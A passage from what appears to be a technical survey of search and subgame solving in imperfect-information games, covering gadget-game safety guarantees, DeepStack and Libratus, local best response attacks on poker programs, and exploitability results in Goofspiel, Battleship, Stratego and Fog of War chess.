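| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The total is highest at $x = 1/2$, so the solver returns the 50/50 blueprint. This avoids "always heads", but it also rejects the equilibrium strategy, because calling heads two-thirds of the time would reduce what the matcher wins from a tails coin from 1 to 2/3. That reduction would be harmless. Against the blueprint, the hider loses 1 by choosing tails and only 1/2 by choosing heads, so the hider could do somewhat better with tails without gaining overall. The gadget game doesn't take this into account.

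Burch and colleagues proved that replacing the blueprint's strategy in a subgame does not make the overall strategy more exploitable if, from the start of the subgame, the opponent's best response earns no more than it did against the blueprint with any hidden hand. This holds because a best-responding opponent values each earlier decision by the best option that follows it. If no way into the subgame has become more valuable and the rest of the game is unchanged, no earlier decision can have become more valuable either.

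The guarantee holds for two-player zero-sum games under several conditions. The payments for stopping must be the opponent's true best-response values against the blueprint, and the solver must find an equilibrium of the gadget game. The subgame must include every combination of hidden hands that the public information allows. Programs that keep only the combinations consistent with their own hand need extra constraints. If the program solves again later in the same hand, it must start from its previous solution rather than the original blueprint.

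Real solvers satisfy these conditions only approximately. Burch and colleagues show that solving again raises exploitability by at most

$$(n-1)\,\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_R.$$

$n$ is the number of hands the opponent could hold at the start of the subgame, and $\varepsilon_S$ is an upper bound on how much the opponent could gain with any one of them by playing better against the original strategy. The last term, $\varepsilon_R$, is the new strategy's exploitability within the gadget game. In the last betting round of Texas hold'em, $n$ is 1,081, so in the worst case a small error per hand is multiplied by 1,080.

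### Using the opponent's mistakes

Brown and Sandholm found a way to use the slack that the gadget game ignores. In their coin game, the guesser's blueprint is to guess heads half the time, guess tails a quarter of the time and forfeit otherwise. Forfeiting gives the holder 1 and is never a good idea. The holder's blueprint is to keep the coin three-quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. A solver that assumes the holder follows this blueprint calculates a 60% chance of heads when the holder keeps the coin, so it always guesses heads.

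The table shows what a best-responding holder earns on average against each method's guesser strategy. Under perfect play the holder earns nothing on average, so this average is the guesser's exploitability.

| Method | Guess heads | Guess tails | Forfeit | Holder's best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Gadget game, worst solution | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
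| Max-margin solving | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0 | 0.375 |
| Max-margin solving with gifts | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Equilibrium | 25% | 75% | 0 | 0 |

Solving the plain gadget game can produce any strategy that, for each hidden hand, gives the opponent no more than the blueprint does, including the blueprint itself with its pointless forfeits. Max-margin solving maximises the smallest improvement over the blueprint across all the opponent's hidden hands.

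Gifts take the holder's earlier choice into account. Against the blueprint, a holder with heads earns 0 on average by keeping the coin and 0.50 by selling it. Keeping it therefore gives away 0.50, so the guesser can let heads earn up to 0.50 more and concentrate on tails. Max-margin solving still doesn't reach the equilibrium. With the gift, the limit on what the holder may earn by keeping the coin is 0.50 for both heads and tails, and max-margin solving pushes both equally far below it, to 0. Pushing heads below 0.50 doesn't help the guesser, because a holder with heads would then sell.

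A program can use each gift only once. Suppose a public random event sends play into one of two identical subgames with equal probability. If the program solved only one of them again, it could let a holder with heads earn 1 there, because the holder's average would still be only 0.50. But a program that solves whichever subgame it reaches would also let the holder earn 1 in the other, so keeping the coin would earn 1 on average. An opponent who plans ahead faces every solution the program would compute, including those for subgames not reached in a particular hand. Brown and Sandholm therefore divide each gift among the subgames.

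All solutions to the gadget game are safe, but some can be better than the one in the table. For example, guessing heads and tails equally often also solves the plain gadget game, and it reduces the holder's average to 0.25, below the 0.375 under max-margin solving. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), by the same three researchers who wrote the Matching Pennies example, studies how to choose among these solutions. It uses stricter definitions of equilibrium that require sensible play even in positions that the solution never reaches.

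Brown and Sandholm also tried relaxing the guarantee. They replaced the opponent's best-response values against the blueprint with estimates of what each hand would earn against the best strategy obtainable by changing only the subgames. With max-margin solving, the new strategy is at most $2\Delta$ more exploitable than that best strategy, where $\Delta$ is the largest error in the estimates. If the estimates are poor, the new strategy can be more exploitable than the blueprint.

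They had reason to trust the estimates, because a poor blueprint can still estimate values well. In one simplified poker game, solving a version 0.02% of the full size produced strategies that a best response could beat by 112 thousandths of a big blind per hand in one seat and 21 in the other, but the estimate of the game's value was off by only about 2 thousandths. In their tests, strategies that used estimates were usually less exploitable than strictly safe ones.

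This relaxation also helps with bets that the blueprint doesn't include. Earlier programs rounded such a bet to the nearest size they knew, treating a bet of \$101 as \$100. Nested subgame solving builds and solves a new subgame immediately after the bet, and again after each further unexpected bet. Because the blueprint has no strategy for these situations, it has no exact best-response values for them, and the program has to use estimates. Libratus, the program that beat four top professionals at no-limit hold'em in January 2017, used this method.

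### DeepStack's bound

DeepStack, another no-limit hold'em program from that period, has no blueprint. It uses continual re-solving, in which it solves again every time it has to act and then discards the solution (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017, *DeepStack*). Between actions it stores only its own range (the probability that it holds each possible hand) and an upper limit on what the opponent can earn with each hand.

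After its own action, DeepStack updates its range by Bayes' rule and replaces the limits with newly computed ones. When a public card appears, it uses the limits its last solution gave for that card and removes impossible hands from its range. After the opponent acts, it changes neither the range nor the limits, so in principle an opponent can't mislead it by betting unusually.

DeepStack solves each situation with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), an algorithm that repeatedly plays both sides of the game. At each decision, CFR tracks how much more each action would have earned than the strategies it has used so far, and it favours actions that would have earned more. The average strategy over all iterations approaches an equilibrium.

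In the early betting rounds, the tree is too large to solve to the end of the hand, so a value network estimates the results beyond a certain depth. It receives the public cards, the pot size and both players' ranges, and returns a value for every hand either player could hold. The ranges change with each iteration of CFR, so the program must run the network again each time.

Moravčík and colleagues proved that after $d$ re-solving steps with $T$ iterations each, DeepStack's exploitability is at most

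$$\frac{(d+1)\,k}{\sqrt{T}} + (2d+1)\,j\,\varepsilon.$$

The constants $k$ and $j$ depend on the game and on how the program divides it into subgames. The error $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the network's errors over all the opponent's hands.

More iterations shrink only the first term of the bound. Suppose a program re-solves three times in a hand, and that at 1,000 iterations $k/\sqrt{T}$ is 10 and $j\varepsilon$ is 2, both in thousandths of a big blind. The bound is then 40 + 14 = 54. With four times as many iterations it is 20 + 14 = 34, and with 100 times as many it is 4 + 14 = 18.

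In Go, a longer search builds a deeper tree, which eventually reaches finished games and no longer needs the network. In poker, extra iterations of CFR go over the same tree again, so the network's error stays. Developers can reduce it only by training a better network or letting the program look further ahead. In the last two betting rounds, DeepStack solves to the end of the hand, so its value network matters mostly early in the hand.

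The bound also requires the network's error to stay below $\varepsilon$ in every situation the solver queries, but training reduces the average error over randomly generated situations. An adversary could look for betting sequences that lead to the situations with the largest errors. The bound is only an upper limit, however, so a program with a large network error might still be hard to exploit.

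DeepStack doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. To act within a few seconds, it considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and betting everything, and Moravčík and colleagues state that the guarantee therefore doesn't hold. They also set the opponent's limits using values from the solver's play against itself instead of the best-response values the theorem requires. They had no theoretical justification for this, but the resulting strategies were generally less exploitable in preliminary tests on smaller games.

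When DeepStack is first to act in a new betting round, it also reintroduces a belief about the opponent by giving 90% weight to an estimate of their range from its previous solution. In that part of the calculation, the opponent has to continue into the subgame. This speeds up solving, but the guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is wrong.

### Cutting the search off early

Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) handled the depth limit differently in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. Their example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win or loss counts double if either player chose scissors. In equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%.

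Against an equilibrium opponent, all three first moves have a value of exactly 0. A search that stops after the first move therefore cannot use these values to find the right mixture, even though they are correct. In Go, by contrast, a search one move deep with perfect values would play perfectly.

Brown and colleagues let the opponent choose, at the depth limit, among several strategies for the rest of the game. The opponent must make the same choice in all situations it can't tell apart. If the options are "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors", the search has enough information to find the 40/40/20 mixture, and it does.

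The result of the search depends on which strategies the opponent can choose from. If we leave out "always scissors", the best answer to the other two is to play paper 80% of the time and scissors 20%, with an expected win of 0.4 per game. An opponent who always plays scissors would win an average of 1.6 per game against that mix. This kind of search can therefore create a weakness against any continuation that its designers left out.

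Brown and colleagues proved that their method finds an equilibrium strategy if the program has played an equilibrium strategy up to that point and is given both what the opponent's best response would earn with each hand at the start of the subgame and the program's own results against every possible continuation. No program can meet these conditions in full hold'em. Their program, Modicum, uses ten continuations in the first betting round and four in the second. One of the four is the opponent's blueprint, and the others are versions of it that fold, call or raise more often.

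This restriction still leaves the opponent many strategies, because the opponent chooses separately in each situation. Ten options in each of 100 situations allow $10^{100}$ combinations. In a smaller poker game, exploitability fell as Brown and colleagues added continuations. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of continuations. Modicum beat two former champion programs.

### A fixed regularisation strategy

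Kubicek and colleagues showed in 2026 that a solver can limit the weaknesses that solving again adds, even without a gadget game. Their solver trains a neural network further during play and subtracts a penalty from each player's payoff for deviating from a reference strategy, usually the blueprint. The penalty is a constant $\eta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

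Let $\varepsilon$ now stand for the total exploitability of both players' reference strategies. Kubicek and colleagues proved that if the reference stays fixed, the solution differs from it by a total divergence of at most $\varepsilon/\eta$. The players could gain at most $\varepsilon$ by moving away, and each unit of divergence costs $\eta$, so moving further wouldn't pay. A small divergence can only change the payoffs a little, so the total exploitability of the solution is at most

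$$\varepsilon + R\,\sqrt{\frac{4\varepsilon}{\eta}},$$

where $R$ is the largest payoff in the game.

Matching Pennies shows how the penalty works. Suppose the matcher's blueprint is the equilibrium strategy, but the solver estimates that the hider chooses heads 68% of the time. Without a penalty, the solver returns "always heads". With $\eta = 0.2$, the value the researchers used in their experiments, it only multiplies the blueprint's odds of heads by $e^{(0.68-0.64)/0.2} \approx 1.22$, however long it runs. This raises the odds from 2 to 2.44, so the matcher chooses heads 71% of the time.

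Training algorithms of this kind normally move the reference strategy towards the latest solution periodically, to approach an equilibrium of the full game. During play against a fixed belief, each such move lets the strategy drift further.

| Solutions computed, each using the last as its reference | Matcher calls heads | Matcher's exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (blueprint) | 66.7% | 0 |
| 1 | 71.0% | 0.09 |
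| 5 | 84.5% | 0.36 |
| 10 | 93.7% | 0.54 |
| 20 | 99.1% | 0.65 |

With a fixed reference, the search stays in the second row. Kubicek and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments, where a moving reference gradually led to a best response that an opponent could exploit.

The guarantee is weak unless the blueprint is very good. In this example $\varepsilon$ is 0.013 and $R$ is 2, so the bound is about 1.05, while the matcher's exploitability cannot exceed 2/3. To get the bound below 0.1 with the same penalty, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.0001. A stronger penalty also lowers the bound, but it limits how much the solver can improve a poor blueprint.

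The bound on exploitability also covers the full strategy only when the solver works on the whole game. When it solves a subgame with a fixed belief, the bound limits exploitability only within that subgame, and the full strategy can be more exploitable. Kubicek and colleagues argue that a strong blueprint usually leaves little to gain in each subgame, so the strategy should not change much in practice, but they acknowledge that exploitability may rise in the worst case. Their proofs treat a strategy as a single plan for the entire game, whereas their networks choose probabilities separately at each decision.

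The fixed reference still has an advantage over the gadget game, because its limit on how far the strategy can move also holds in subgames that include only the states consistent with the program's own information. Gadget games need extra constraints in these subgames.

Kubicek and colleagues also adapted the gadget game to neural networks, so a program doesn't have to list every state in the subgame. A second model generates possible hidden states, and a small temporary network learns when the opponent would stop. The opponent's payoff for stopping is the value network's estimate of their expected payoff when both sides follow the blueprint. The theorem requires the opponent's best-response value instead, so errors in the estimate weaken the guarantee. In their tests on small games, this version substantially improved weak blueprints but sometimes made the strongest ones slightly more exploitable.

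## Exploitability of hidden-information agents with and without search

No-limit hold'em is too large for anyone to calculate a program's exploitability exactly, so researchers attack the full-size programs to get lower bounds on it and measure the effect of search exactly in smaller games. The hold'em results below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand. On this scale, professionals consider a win rate of 50 sizable, and a player who folds every hand loses 750.

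### Local best response

The strongest Go adversaries took thousands of GPU-days to train. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) proposed an attack on poker programs that needs no training. The attack, local best response (LBR), plays against the program and looks only one action ahead. It requires the probability that the program would take each action with each hand it could hold.

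At the start of a hand, LBR assigns equal probability to each of the 1,326 two-card hands the program could hold, except those containing a card that LBR holds. When the program acts, LBR multiplies the probability of each hand by how often the program takes that action with it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the program would bet 80% of the time with a pair of aces and 20% of the time with a pair of twos, a bet makes aces four times as likely as twos.

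To choose its own action, LBR assumes that nobody will bet again afterwards, except that the program may fold immediately. It values a bet of size $a$ at

$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\bigl[w(P+a) - (1-w)(c+a)\bigr],$$

where $P$ is the pot, $c$ is what LBR would have to pay to call, $f$ is the chance that the program folds, and $w$ is LBR's chance of beating the hands that don't fold. Suppose the pot is 100 and LBR has nothing to call. If it bets 100, the program folds half the time, and LBR beats the remaining hands 35% of the time. The bet is worth $0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times (0.35 \times 200 - 0.65 \times 100) = 52.5$. If LBR would beat 45% of all the program's hands, checking is worth 45, so LBR bets.

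LBR plays a legal poker strategy, so a true best response to the program wins at least as much on average. Because the players swap seats after every hand, the value of the game is zero, and LBR's average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

The bound can be loose because LBR is greedy. Lisý and Bowling tested LBR against a player who always calls, with 200 big blinds in each stack. The best response waits until all the cards are dealt, then bets everything if its chance of winning is above one half. It does so on half the hands, wins three quarters of them and loses the rest, so it earns $200 \times \tfrac12 \times (\tfrac34 - \tfrac14) = 50$ big blinds per hand. When LBR could bet in every round, it won only 34, because it bet everything as soon as it was ahead. It won 49 when it had to call through the first two rounds, and the full 50 when it could bet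 only in the last round.

### Programs that play from a stored strategy

Lisý and Bowling attacked programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including Slumbot and Act1, which finished second and third in 2016. These programs followed a blueprint throughout the hand, so they grouped similar hands and rounded unfamiliar bets.

The researchers also tested a strategy called Full Cards, which treats every hand separately but includes only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, and bet everything. It took almost two terabytes of memory and about 14 CPU-years to compute, even with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200.

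The table shows how much LBR won. The last column gives its results against DeepStack, which Moravčík and colleagues tested in the same way. Before the flop (the first three public cards), LBR could only call in some of the four settings and could only fold or call in the others.

| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Full Cards | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call in every round | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 | −428 |
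| Pot-sized bet or all-in, last two rounds | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 | −383 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 | −775 |
| 56 bet sizes on the flop only | 983 | 1,227 | 847 | 1,008 | −602 |

Each of the three competition programs would lose at least four times as much to a best response as it would by folding every hand. In the 2016 competition, less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three programs in their matches with each other. Slumbot also finished ahead of Act1, although LBR won more from Slumbot than from Act1. Direct matches between these programs were therefore a poor measure of how exploitable they were.

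Most of the weakness came from grouping hands. The competition programs almost always had the pot-sized and all-in bets among their bet sizes, so rounding can't explain the large losses in the second row. Full Cards doesn't group hands, and LBR lost to it when limited to Full Cards' own bet sizes. With 56 sizes, from a twentieth of the pot to about 95 times the pot, LBR won 2,403. Randomising the rounding reduced that to 1,981, with a margin of error of 224. With only five sizes, LBR still won 1,849.

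Full Cards also shows that an agent can be exploitable even when LBR loses to it. With play restricted to the four actions that Full Cards models, the researchers could compute a true best response, which won 90 per hand. LBR lost 536 per hand in the same game.

### Why LBR found no profit against DeepStack

Because DeepStack re-solves at every decision, it doesn't have to round the opponent's bet or group its own hands when it acts. It therefore lacks the two weaknesses that LBR exploited in the other programs. The difference is clearest in the third row of the table, where the bets that beat Full Cards by 2,403 lost 775 to DeepStack.

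DeepStack and the other programs differ in much more than whether they search, so this comparison isn't a controlled test of search. It also doesn't show that DeepStack's exploitability is near zero. Moravčík and colleagues say that either DeepStack is much less exploitable than the earlier programs or finding its flaws takes a more sophisticated attack.

The last row targets the flop, where DeepStack depends most on its value network. But after betting on the flop, LBR could only fold or call for the rest of the hand, so a weakness that requires betting on the flop and again later would not appear in this test. LBR also never raised before the flop in any of the four settings.

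Moravčík and colleagues repeated the second test with different sets of bets for DeepStack to choose from at the start of its look-ahead. LBR lost 479 when DeepStack had only a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet, 383 with the default bets and 406 with a larger set. Each figure has a margin of error of about 217, which is too large to rank the three versions. They kept the number of solving iterations the same, so the test doesn't show whether more computation makes DeepStack harder to exploit.

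Extra tests of this kind would take little compute compared with the attacks on Go programs. A program that solves subgames finds its strategy for all possible hands at once, so LBR with 56 bet sizes would need about 57 times the computation of an ordinary hand and no training beforehand.

DeepStack also played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals in late 2016 and won by 486 per hand after an adjustment for luck. Eleven players completed the full 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. It beat the other by an estimated 70, with a margin of error of 119. These results are against particular opponents, who had no access to DeepStack's strategy. Some of them played several games at once, and only the top three won prize money.

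### Libratus and its overnight repairs

Libratus used a blueprint early in each hand and re-solved subgames closer to the end. During its match against four professionals, it also extended the blueprint overnight to cover missing bets that its opponents had used.

These repairs resemble the retraining of KataGo on ring positions, because they close gaps that opponents have already found. They also closed gaps before the same four people could keep using them over several weeks. The match result therefore describes a program that changed during play, while exploitability describes a fixed strategy. Like DeepStack's results against professionals, the result measures wins, not exploitability.

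Brown and Sandholm tested the solving methods behind Libratus more directly in shortened versions of hold'em, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. In flop hold'em, they first computed blueprints that sorted 1,286,792 distinct situations per betting sequence into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups, then re-solved the game from the flop onwards. The table gives the exploitability in the larger of their two versions, which allows more bets.

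| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint without search | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe solving (fixed belief) | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Gadget game | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Max-margin solving | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Gadget game with estimated values | 52.6 | 41.9 | 30.1 |
| Estimated values, gifts and allowance for estimation errors | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

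Unsafe solving reduced exploitability in eight of the nine tests across the three games. In the larger version of flop hold'em, it cut exploitability by 77% with the coarsest blueprint but raised it almost tenfold with the finest. In the smaller version, it reduced the exploitability of a 30,000-group blueprint from 9.1 to 0.55, so tests on that game alone would not have revealed the increase.

The plain gadget game lowered exploitability by 27% to 52% in all nine tests. Using estimated values usually lowered it further. In the last column, using estimates alone did worse than both strictly safe methods, but adding an allowance for estimation errors reversed this.

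The quality of the blueprint still affected exploitability after search. With 200 groups, the best method in the table had an exploitability of 49.3, slightly worse than the 30,000-group blueprint without search. The smaller flop game gave a similar result, 10.2 against 9.1. In turn hold'em, which continues for another betting round, search helped a poor blueprint much more. It lowered the exploitability of the coarsest blueprint from 684.6 to 116.8, well below the 345.5 of the finest blueprint without search.

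These tests compare methods and blueprints but don't vary how long the solver runs. They also allow only a few bet sizes, so they don't measure the weaknesses that come from rounding unusual bets.

### Search that starts from a strong blueprint

The last column of the table raises the question of whether search becomes more dangerous as the blueprint improves. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* tests this in three small games. Leduc hold'em uses six cards, with one private card for each player and one public card. In Goofspiel, each player has cards numbered 1 to 5 and bids one for each prize. The higher bid wins, and the players learn who won but not which card the opponent played. The third is a small version of Liar's dice.

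For each game, the researchers took 25 blueprints from successive stages of CFR and created another 20 by choosing random probabilities. They solved every subgame at a fixed point in the game, combined the solutions with the blueprint, and computed the exploitability of the combined strategy. Unsafe solving did well when the blueprint was poor, but it did worse as the blueprint improved.

When the blueprint is poor, the solver can correct large mistakes, and the benefit can outweigh the harm from a wrong belief. A blueprint near equilibrium leaves little to correct, but the solver can still pick a badly exploitable strategy, as in Matching Pennies.

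The researchers kept the gadget game but changed which of its solutions the solver picks. In an ordinary gadget game, if the opponent prefers to stop rather than enter the subgame, the solver has no reason to play well there. Their solver makes the opponent enter with every hand at least a tiny fraction of the time, and this minimum is larger for hands that the blueprint would bring to the subgame more often. The solver then has to play sensibly against every hand, and the guarantee of the gadget game still holds.

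This change never noticeably raised exploitability and in some cases cut it by more than half compared with an ordinary solution. With the plain gadget game, it matched the gains of unsafe solving without the risk. The solver needed more iterations to converge fully, but stopping early gave results no worse than the ordinary method's.

The researchers also played different solving methods against each other in larger versions of Goofspiel and Liar's dice, using ten trained value functions, and recorded each method's lowest win rate against any opponent. In Goofspiel, unsafe solving did well and max-margin solving did poorly, but max-margin solving did better than unsafe solving in Liar's dice. The improved gadget game did well in both. The researchers call the lowest win rate a very limited approximation of exploitability, because none of the methods was trying to exploit its opponent.

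### Tree search with sampled hidden cards

Some programs adapt the tree search used in Go to games with hidden information. Before each pass down the tree, the program samples hidden cards consistent with what it has seen. It then treats positions that look the same to the player about to act as a single position in the tree. Li and colleagues measured the exploitability of this method in Leduc hold'em, Liar's dice and Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck. Their programs had no trained networks in this test and used either random playouts or rules written by language models.

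The search rule mattered more than the number of passes. Li and colleagues used language models to evolve a new rule for choosing which moves to explore. In Kuhn poker, this rule was less exploitable with 50 passes than the standard rule with 1,000; in Leduc, it needed 100 passes to achieve this. They did not optimise the rule for exploitability, so the improvement was a side effect of winning more games.

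Adding evolved priors and value estimates lowered exploitability to 0.907 in Leduc and 0.475 in Liar's dice, averaged over the seats and measured in each game's own units. Then replacing the standard way of sampling hidden cards with one that guesses them from the opponent's actions raised exploitability to 1.207 and 0.570.

A best response can act to make such a guess wrong, which is the same danger as in unsafe solving. In all these cases, the program was still far from an equilibrium strategy.

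Li and colleagues also tested search in larger card games, where they could only measure performance against other programs. In Hearts, search had no systematic advantage over the rules it started from. In bridge, it improved on bidding without search, but some versions tended to bid too high and lost more points to the program WBridge5 than a search guided by neural networks did.

### Search added to trained policy networks

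Libratus began with a stored table of probabilities, but many newer programs begin with a policy network trained through self-play. DeepMind used Regularized Nash Dynamics, a training method for hidden-information games, to build a Stratego program that played at the level of human experts. Kubicek and colleagues designed a search that continues this training during play.

The researchers first tested the method in five-card Goofspiel, Leduc hold'em and Battleship on a two-by-two board with one ship of length two. In each game they used three blueprints, taken near the start, in the middle and at the end of training. The program had 2, 5 or 10 seconds of extra training at each decision. They worked through the game one layer at a time, because each later search depends on the earlier ones, then combined the results into a complete strategy and computed its exploitability.

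All the search methods improved the most exploitable blueprints, and the gadget game improved them most. This surprised the researchers because fixed-belief methods had often done better in earlier work with stored tables. They think the result is partly due to limiting how far the fixed-belief methods could move from the blueprint.

With the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc, the gadget game seemed to make the program slightly more exploitable, even with the longest search. Kubicek and colleagues suggest two explanations. The guarantee applies only when the solver has converged, so small errors in early subgames could accumulate in later ones. Training also has several sources of random error, including the sampled hidden states and the estimated payoff for stopping.

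A simpler experiment shows how this can happen during a single search. It started from blueprints with an exploitability below 0.02 in one-move games such as rock-paper-scissors. The gadget game at first made them much more exploitable, because the small network that decides when the opponent stops begins with random weights. Exploitability fell as the search continued, but settled slightly above the blueprints' level.

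DeepStack and later programs such as ReBeL and Student of Games need executable rules for the game and must track every hidden state consistent with the public information. In large versions of Goofspiel, a single decision can involve more than $10^{18}$ states. Kubíček and Lisý (2025) address both requirements in *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*. They train one network to imitate the rules and another to sort each player's private situations into a limited number of groups. During play, CFR then solves a few moves ahead in this simplified game.

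The amount of computation the search needs depends on the number of groups. With $L$ groups per player, $A$ actions, $D$ steps of look-ahead and $T$ possible continuations at the end, the tree has up to $L^2A^{2D}T^2$ final positions. For 10 groups, 15 actions and 5 continuations, that is up to 562,500 final positions with one step of look-ahead and about 127 million with two.

The experiments measured exploitability exactly in five-card Goofspiel and a small version of the bidding game Oshi-Zumo, using ten training runs of 100,000 games. With one-step lookahead and enough groups of private situations, the program was less exploitable than a policy network trained on the same number of games. Its exploitability stayed above zero even when every private situation in Goofspiel had its own group, mainly because the learned model predicted some rewards wrongly. Deeper search in an inaccurate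 model could not remove that error, much as extra CFR iterations do not remove the error in DeepStack's value network.

### Win rates in Goofspiel and Battleship

For larger games, Kubíček and Lisý played their program against networks trained with Regularized Nash Dynamics. The table gives the program's win rate over more than 100,000 games for each way it grouped private situations.

| Grouping based on | Goofspiel, 10 cards | Goofspiel, 13 cards | Goofspiel, 15 cards |
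|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves only | 54.5% | 60.7% | 80.5% |
| The trained policy | 61.6% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Search won more than half the games in every case, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the grouping. An earlier method by Kubíček, Burch and Lisý, which also added search to a policy network, won only 52% of games with 13 cards. It searched only when the subgame was small enough, which Kubíček and Lisý think hardly ever happened in a game of this size.

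The opponents in these games played their trained policies without search. The results show that search makes the new program stronger against such networks, but they do not bound its exploitability, because the opponents were not trained to beat it.

Kubicek and colleagues' tests in larger games have the same limit. They used ten-card Goofspiel and Battleship on 7×7 and 10×10 boards, with 10 or 30 seconds of search per decision. The opponent was a blueprint from a different training run. To make the comparison fairer, it received the same extra time to continue its general training from the start of the game.

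Search won over 80% of Battleship games. The fixed-belief methods often beat the gadget game, the opposite of what happened with weak blueprints in the exact tests. The researchers suggest that the gadget game learns more slowly during play because it reduces each update when the opponent is likely to stop. So the method that wins most against a fixed opponent may not be the hardest to exploit.

Extra time didn't help every method. One fixed-belief version, which makes the subgame smaller by considering only the hidden states consistent with the player's own information, seemed to do worse with more computation, while the version that considers all states consistent with the public information improved. The 30-second estimates are less precise because they come from fewer games, around 500 on the smaller Battleship board compared with 1,500 at 10 seconds.

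The researchers also had to reset the network to the blueprint after every game. All situations share the same weights, so changes made for one affected the program's play in others, and keeping those changes might gradually spoil its general strategy.

### Stratego and Fog of War chess

Sokota and colleagues introduced the Stratego program Ataraxos in 2025. It combines a policy network trained through self-play with search during play, and it reached a superhuman level. According to Kubicek and colleagues, its search simulates a single training update at each decision. The size of that update limits how much more exploitable the program can become, but also how much it can improve.

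In Kubicek and colleagues' small games, this method improved weak blueprints. In the large games, all their other methods beat it, and its gains in Battleship were small. These tests used a version of the search with much smaller networks, so we can't infer from them how exploitable Ataraxos is. The results suggest that the search's limit on changes may trade some playing strength for less risk.

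Obscuro (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. Its search considers only some of the positions that the public information allows, because listing them all would be impractical. The usual gadget-game guarantee therefore doesn't automatically apply. Obscuro solves both the plain gadget game and the max-margin version and uses a rule of thumb to choose between the results.

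Obscuro is also superhuman, and *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* identifies subgame solving as the main reason. Both programs are called superhuman because of their results against strong players, not because their exploitability was calculated, so either could still have a weakness like KataGo's.

Local best response (LBR) can't easily test these programs because it has to update a probability for every hidden state. That is quick for the 1,326 possible two-card poker hands but impractical for every possible arrangement of pieces in Stratego. An adversary trained against the frozen program, like the Go adversaries, could learn from its own observations without tracking those probabilities.
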